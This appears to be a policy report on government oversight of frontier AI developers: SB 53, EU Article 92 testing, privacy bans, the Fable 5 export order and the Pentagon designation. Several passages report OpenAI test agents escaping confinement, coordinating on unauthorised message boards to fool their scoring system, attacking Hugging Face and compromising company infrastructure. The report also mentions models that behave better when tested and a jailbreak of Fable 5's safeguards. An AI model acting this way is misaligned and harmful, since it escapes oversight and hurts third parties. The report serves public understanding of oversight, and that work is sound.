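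The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the attack fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. One could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes, but Bonta would also have had to prove the higher catastrophic risk.

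SB 53 is also a weak source of evidence. It gives the attorney general no special right to inspect a model or demand files, so he relies on the same investigative subpoena he could send to any other business. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can share them with him but keeps them from the public. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the state's Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 offers little beyond penalties. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which Attorney General Rob Bonta says he wants.

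The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has given California's attorney general several chances to use SB 53. In February 2026 it complained that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards against misalignment in models at that level. The Midas Project said these were missing. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

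*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a simpler allegation that the group made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework under which it would rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says it assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and that the new document only explains how its practices match legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no separate assessment for loss of control.

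Bonta is not known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 for any of these releases or against any other developer. The September allegation looks easier to prove than the February one, because anyone can check whether a rating was published. But developers write their own frameworks, so punishing one for breaking a specific promise may lead others to promise less. Bonta could still be investigating, or could add an SB 53 claim to his lawsuit.

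New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. Under the state's default rule for laws passed in the spring, it will also take effect on 1 January 2027 unless it sets a different date. Neither state can penalise a developer under its new law until that law takes effect. The federal government is trying to displace such laws.

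### OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI in 2025 than any subpoena has, without going to court. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. In December 2024 it proposed a reorganisation in which the company would run the business and the nonprofit would become a shareholder without control. OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object, because either could have sued to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general supervises charities incorporated there, including OpenAI's, and California's attorney general protects charitable assets held in the state.

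OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision partly to talks with the two offices. On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Between them, the documents record these commitments:

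- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings as an observer.
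- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI will remain in California and keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

This was not a use of power by the definition used here. Neither attorney general is publicly known to have issued an order or a subpoena, and Jennings's statement amounts to a decision not to act. Bonta's memorandum comes closer because OpenAI signed it, but it resembles a settlement reached before a lawsuit, since the company could have refused the terms and fought in court.

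This is still strong evidence of actual power, because OpenAI publicly proposed one structure and then adopted another, which left a rare record of what it had wanted to do. Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion, and former employees and charities campaigned against it, so the attorneys general were not the only source of pressure. Some of the commitments also kept existing arrangements in place, because the safety committee had been able to delay releases since 2024. But OpenAI could have abolished that committee at any time, and now it would have to break an undertaking to two law enforcement offices to do so.

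Timing gave the attorneys general much of their leverage. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment by as much as $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of 2025. A lawsuit could have cost OpenAI that money even if the company eventually won. An enforcer that subpoenas a company about an old incident can't withhold anything the company needs as much.

The commitments did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The committee's explicit power to stop a model applies to releases, and the agents escaped during testing. The committee could also have required better safeguards in testing, if it knew about the problem. Bonta had insisted that the OpenAI Foundation should oversee safety, and his lawsuit names it as a defendant alongside the company.

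## Testing and inspecting models

Even if an enforcer subpoenas everything OpenAI's staff wrote about a model, somebody still has to run the model to find out how it would behave in a situation nobody at OpenAI tried. In 2026, Western governments appear to have run models only when the developer agreed or had published the model for anyone to download.

Documents are better evidence than tests of what a company knew and decided. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's records could show when its staff first noticed that agents were using unauthorised message boards. But documents can't prove whether the agents would escape again under OpenAI's new safeguards. An examiner with access to the model could check this by repeating the test. However, a test covers only one version of a model, and developers replace versions every few months. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better than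 usual.

How much a test reveals depends on the examiner's access. Through an API, an examiner can send prompts and read the replies, but the developer's filters may block the most dangerous of them. A version without filters shows what the model itself can do. An examiner who has the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can study the model's internal processes or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Source code reveals less about behaviour because it mostly sets out how to train and run the model.

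### What Article 92 allows

The European Commission can demand access to a model through an API and source code under Article 92. Under its implementing regulation, that access can also include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also set a minimum connection speed, since a developer could otherwise grant access but make it too slow for a large evaluation.

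The company may also have to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise it could see what the Commission was looking for and adjust the model before the next round of tests.

Before demanding access, the AI Office can hold talks with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, but Article 92 does not let officials enter a data centre and copy the model.

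The Commission can choose its outside experts from the AI Act's scientific panel or through an open call. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because evaluators usually gain experience with unreleased models through agreements with the developers. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A developer can object to an appointment but can't veto it.

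The Commission had probably not ordered any evaluation by early December 2026. Its spokesperson at that time mentioned only requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. An order to another developer could have stayed confidential, but there are no reports of one.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has no legal power to demand a model, and neither does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both have nevertheless tested many frontier models, some before release.

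In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The UK institute has worked with the same leading developers since 2023. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which covers information-sharing with the institute, isn't legally binding.

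These tests have changed products. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could take over the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic let both institutes attack early versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons, and rebuilt part of the system after the institutes found a general way around it. Companies have good reason to cooperate with such testing, because they get skilled attackers for free and can fix what the attackers find before anyone else hears about it.

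The public has less control over what it learns. OpenAI and Anthropic described these flaws themselves in September 2025, after fixing them. The institutes also publish their own results, including joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But when the UK institute summarised its tests of more than 30 models in December 2025, it mostly left out the models' names. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its agreements in full, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could block an unwelcome finding.

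Governments can test a model without the developer's agreement if the developer has published the weights. CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, this way in September 2025. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that EU agencies were testing Chinese models on their own secure computers by October 2026. Western governments can therefore examine some Chinese models more easily than the best American ones.

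### Why the UK tested Mythos first

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within about a week, the UK institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

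The EU had to wait until September, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received a later version.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos; the UK institute tests it; the EU starts pressing for access |
| Late May | Anthropic offers ENISA access |
| Mid-June to early July | A US government order bars foreigners from using Mythos 5 |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers under the AI Act take effect |
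| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; ENISA has access within about a week |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

For most of this period the Commission, like the UK institute, had no legal power to demand access to Mythos and was negotiating for it. But the institute had more than two years' experience of testing models and had already worked with Anthropic.

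The EU wanted to test Mythos, and TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the Commission was also seeking access for European companies. Anthropic then proposed that ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, members could use the model only for defensive security work.

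That kind of use can give the developer access to the user's systems, a problem that a laboratory test largely avoids. In June, Anthropic and the EU still had to settle what access the company would gain to EU systems through Mythos, as diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that talks over the type and scope of ENISA's access to the model went on for months.

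The US government made the delay worse. White House officials had already rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations. They then shut out foreign users for more than two weeks in June and July, as cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade* reported, and foreign institutions' access remained uncertain after that. The UK institute benefited from timing as well as expertise, because it had published its results two months before the order against foreign users.

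The Commission could use its powers from 2 August, but ENISA did not get access until more than five weeks later. The prospect of a formal demand may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary but has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the law wasn't decisive. The company had offered the Commission a model in May, before the powers existed, and it supplied Astra almost immediately in September.

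ENISA got both models by agreement. Its tests weren't Article 92 evaluations, because that power belongs to the AI Office and the Commission. The Next Web still treats the tests as an early example of the AI Act in operation, and the findings could help the AI Office decide whether to order an evaluation. Their usefulness will depend on which configuration of Mythos ENISA received, since strict safeguards could hide some of the model's abilities. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which one.

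Voluntary access also proved unreliable for the UK. Bloomberg reported that by September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and had given it to neither ENISA nor the UK institute. An EU official told AFP that Europe could face similar delays again (via The New Indian Express). Article 92 should help when a company is reluctant, but it would help much less if the US government barred the company from complying, because the company would then have to break either American or European law.

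### Six days at OpenAI

For the review by METR and Redwood Research, three outside researchers studied records of a real incident inside the company. Neither ENISA nor the UK institute is known to have had this kind of access. Anyone testing a finished model through an API would have missed most of what the researchers found, because it concerned how hundreds of agents had worked together.

According to MeriTalk, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing experiments on how to fool the system that scored them. The researchers concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. This suggests that, to prevent similar attacks, developers should examine how they score agents as well as how they confine them. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

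The review also had gaps that Hawley didn't complain about. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, outside the week that the researchers mainly studied, and the researchers didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident.

Legal powers could have filled some of these gaps. The Commission could have demanded access to that internal model under Article 92, although OpenAI might have argued that the AI Act didn't cover a model it hadn't released. It could also have requested records from before and after the week in July under Article 91, but it couldn't have summoned OpenAI's staff to explain when they first knew about the agents' behaviour. The FTC or California's attorney general could have demanded that testimony, but neither has a specific power to test the model. No single Western authority could easily have tested the model, obtained the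 records and questioned the staff.

An official investigation would probably also have taken longer. METR published its findings six weeks after the attack, and Hawley and California's attorney general both used information that was public by then. The public has so far learned more from the voluntary review than from the Commission's compulsory requests, even though OpenAI decided who got access and what to redact.

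In his letter, Hawley asked OpenAI for its agreements with the reviewers and its reasons for limiting their access. The answers would help establish whether the gaps came from a lack of time or from OpenAI's restrictions. Six days is very little time to review an incident involving more than a thousand agents, so the short schedule probably contributed to the gaps.

### Evaluators inside the companies

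Longer stays by outside evaluators would solve some of these problems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines "embedded" evaluation as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. If evaluators had already been inside OpenAI in May, they might have noticed the message boards before the attack.

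The pledges leave the companies in control. A developer could end the arrangement or keep evaluators away from a sensitive project without breaking any law written for AI, though it might face a consumer-protection claim if it had advertised the evaluators' work to customers. Evaluators who need the company's permission to return may also hesitate to criticise it.

The AI Office plans to discuss these problems with experts and developers at an online workshop in January 2027. Its questions include:

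- whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods;
- how to settle disputes if they want to widen an investigation;
- whether they can publish what access the company refused, as well as what they found;
- when a company can redact or delay a report, and whether the report must say if the redactions affect its conclusions;
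- whether individual evaluators should rotate or wait before taking a job at the company.

An evaluator with clear rights on these points could have avoided several weaknesses in the METR review. But the workshop only gathers advice, and the AI Office has not said it will require embedded evaluation.

EU rules already push developers towards some outside testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires external testing of very capable models unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign and can try to show that it complies with the Act in another way. Henna Virkkunen went further than Article 55 in November, when she told journalists that companies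 must use external experts to test very capable models, as ECO reported.

Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits. An auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework can establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but might never run the model. Such an audit would be closer to an inspection of documents than to an Article 92 evaluation. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also provides for outside auditors, but it is not legally binding.

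### The EU's own test facilities

The Commission also wants to rely less on developers' equipment and staff. In July 2026 it announced that it would fund an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity and support the AI Office's work. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission expects this capacity to be running in 2027. Separately, ENISA and the Commission's research service will build a secure platform with simulated environments where hospitals, banks and power companies can learn to use AI for defence. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler.

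Running a model on the Commission's own computers would let its staff repeat tests without the developer watching. It would also make the Commission responsible for protecting the model from theft, which gives companies a serious reason to resist handing over their weights. According to etailment, the Commission said it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the test environments but wouldn't discuss which models they might supply. The new facilities will have only openly available models to test unless a developer agrees to supply its own or the Commission uses Article 92.

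## Orders, bans and fines

No Western authority appears to have compelled a test of a frontier model, but several governments have forced such a model off their markets without testing it. They mostly relied on older laws about privacy, harmful content and national security. Italy was the first to do so, four months after ChatGPT's release.

### Privacy orders in Italy and elsewhere

The ChatGPT bug of March 2023, which the FTC later asked about, also drew the attention of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 30 March the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets national authorities restrict the use of data in this way. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

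OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 6 and 7 April, offering to cooperate and asking it to lift the ban, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). On 11 April the Garante set its conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, ask users their age and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after an absence of about four weeks.

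The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, publishing the decision on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data, had explained its practices poorly and had no system for checking ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run the publicity campaign as ordered, and it required a new six-month campaign (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said the fine was almost 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

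OpenAI never had to pay the fine. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for its activities across the EU. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally charged OpenAI. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should have handed over the whole case because it had not yet reached a final decision.

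The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. The word "gamed" may be unfair to OpenAI, which told the court that it had set up the Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's first order. But the ruling means that a developer can change its regulator in the middle of a case by establishing itself in another EU country. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one fine, which no longer stands.

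Italy's second ban was on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot had suddenly become popular worldwide. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante barred them from processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though many people could still reach the chatbot through its website. OpenAI had got its ban lifted by offering changes, but DeepSeek's denial that the Garante had any authority over it left little to negotiate.

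Other privacy regulators have acted against frontier developers. South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, in July 2023 for reporting the March breach late. In July 2024 Brazil ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data and threatened it with a daily fine of 50,000 reais, roughly $9,000. Brazil lifted the order eight weeks later, after Meta promised to inform users better and make it easier for them to object.

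These cases were about personal data, which any online business might misuse. In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in a case about copyright and competition, partly because the company had trained its chatbot on publishers' articles without telling them.

### Grok's images

In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted sexualised pictures of real women and some children. xAI owned X, so the same group ran both the model and the platform that spread the pictures.

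Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, each under its own laws on online content. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

British and European regulators opened investigations instead. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating under the Online Safety Act whether X had assessed the risk to British users, removed illegal images quickly and kept children away from pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a service. But it investigated the platform, not the model, because the Act was written mainly for services where users share content with one another and covers chatbots only in part.

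The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It was examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform in the EU. It had already told X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The Commission could not yet use the AI Act, because its powers over models under that Act did not begin until August.

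X had changed the product before the Commission opened its case. On 9 January it limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers, and within a week it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Public disgust, the two national blocks, Ofcom's investigation and a threat of action from California came within the same few days, so it's impossible to say which influenced X most. Neither European investigation had led to a fine over Grok in its first months.

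Grok's pictures did serious harm, but making them didn't require a frontier model. Small companies had been selling "nudify" apps for years. xAI made the problem worse by building Grok into a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

### Registration in China

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before releasing a generative AI service to the public if it could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes any general chatbot. The process is officially a registration, but it works like a licence because the CAC can refuse or delay it.

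The company first tests its own model and training data. A technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard later replaced, set out how:

- The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk.
- In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
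- The company must also check samples of its training data for illegal content.

It then sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can run its own tests on the model before passing the application to the national office. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies got approval.

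The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of approved services but not rejected ones, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

Suspensions are easier to find. In 2024, officials in a district of Chongqing suspended the AI writing function of the Kaishanhou website for 15 days because it had produced banned content. Elsewhere in the city, officials ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT through a website that had not gone through the assessment. In the first stage of a 2025 national campaign against AI misuse, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products. These were mostly small products built on other companies' models, not the leading developers' own.

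China routinely uses a restrictive power, but chiefly to control content. The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups cover discrimination, business misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. The standard also advises companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for this. The required tests do not rule out models that are good at breaking into computers.

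### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later because of a US government order, not because it had found a fault in the model or decided it was unsafe. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account.

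The order left American citizens free to use both models. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had shut everyone out because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Like OpenAI in Italy, it had to withdraw the whole product to comply with an order that restricted only some uses.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, but Amazon and the government had the report and could check its claims.

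The government described the decision differently. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon's report could have prompted the evaluation. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how much it added to Amazon's report.

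The order does not appear to have been only a punishment for Anthropic, which was already in court with the administration over military uses of its models. Together, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) report that on 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about hacking by more than one company's models. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen how an order affected Anthropic.

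#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

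The legal case for the order was doubtful in at least two ways. The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick restricted every foreign national. It's also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export control bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

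The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. If foreign developers can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to the code.

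No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the Commerce Department could use the same argument against another developer. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### What Anthropic gave in return

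On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the licence requirement if the company broke these commitments.

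Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. It had already been giving the government models to test for nearly two years, so some of this was a continuation. The filter, however, is good evidence of actual power, because Anthropic built it to get its product back even though it thought the technique exposed only routine defensive work.

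It's less clear that the public became safer. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, an attacker could have used one of those instead. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected that this order had followed no transparent process grounded in technical facts. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to. The secrecy made the order fast, but other developers couldn't learn from it what level of risk would lead to a ban.

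### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to decide for itself how to use the models within the law. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the department formally notified it in early March. The label comes from procurement laws meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers, such as those under foreign influence, out of sensitive systems. It let the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

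The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

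The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned only its conduct. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

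Lin's ruling remains in force, so the Pentagon can use only one of the two laws. Other federal agencies can still buy Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The designation was a severe use of power, but it wasn't safety oversight. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping a restriction on its model, while most regulators who worry about AI want developers to add restrictions. Anthropic lost defence business but still refused to drop its limits. It had given way to the Commerce Department within weeks, but the department's order had cut off every customer from Anthropic's best model, and in that case the government wanted only better safeguards and closer cooperation.

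### The Commission's warning about recalls

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the European Commission about OpenAI's escaped agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall over particular incidents before.

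It had not begun to do any of this by early December, when it was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

A recall would also be an awkward remedy for what happened. Many of the agents were running in internal tests, some on models that OpenAI had never released. Taking ChatGPT off the European market wouldn't stop tests in California, although the loss of revenue might persuade OpenAI to run them more carefully.

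A fine for late reporting might fit better. OpenAI had sent the Commission a report about agents that used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, but Regnier wouldn't say when it had arrived. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the Graz incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the incident was serious enough to require a report and the report was late, the Commission could seek a fine without showing that any model was too dangerous to sell.

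### How often, and over which dangers?

One common view is that governments often use severe powers against AI developers, but seldom to address dangers specific to frontier models. The table groups the main cases by purpose.

| Purpose | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Italy bars OpenAI from processing Italians' data, March 2023 | ChatGPT returns after four weeks, with changes |
| Privacy | South Korea fines OpenAI, July 2023 | Less than $3,000 |
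| Privacy | Brazil stops Meta training on Brazilians' data, July 2024 | Lifted after eight weeks, with changes |
| Privacy | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Privacy | Italy bars DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, January 2025 | App leaves Italian stores; website still widely reachable |
| Copyright and competition | France fines Google €250 million, March 2024 | Google settles and doesn't contest the facts |
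| Content | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, January 2026 | Lifted after about three weeks and 12 days, with changes |
| Content | The Commission and Ofcom investigate X over Grok, January 2026 | No fine over Grok in the first months |
| Content | China requires approval before release, since August 2023 | Hundreds of approvals; refusals unpublished |
| National security | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, early 2026 | Courts split; Anthropic keeps its limits |
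| National security | US restricts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Lifted after 18 days, with changes |
| Catastrophic risk | None known | California and Arkansas have asked courts for orders |

"Often" is true of China but an exaggeration elsewhere. Outside China, the table lists ten bans, orders and fines between March 2023 and June 2026, or about three a year, excluding the two investigations and counting Indonesia and Malaysia separately. The table probably misses some smaller cases. It also leaves out the many government bans on using DeepSeek on officials' devices, because those bind officials and not the developer.

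The second half of the claim is mostly right. Nine of the ten measures concerned personal data, copyright, sexual images or a dispute with a military customer. The exception is the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which concerned what hackers could do with a highly capable model. The table lists it under national security because both legal grounds in Lutnick's letter concern national security, but widespread hacking could also count as a catastrophic risk.

 

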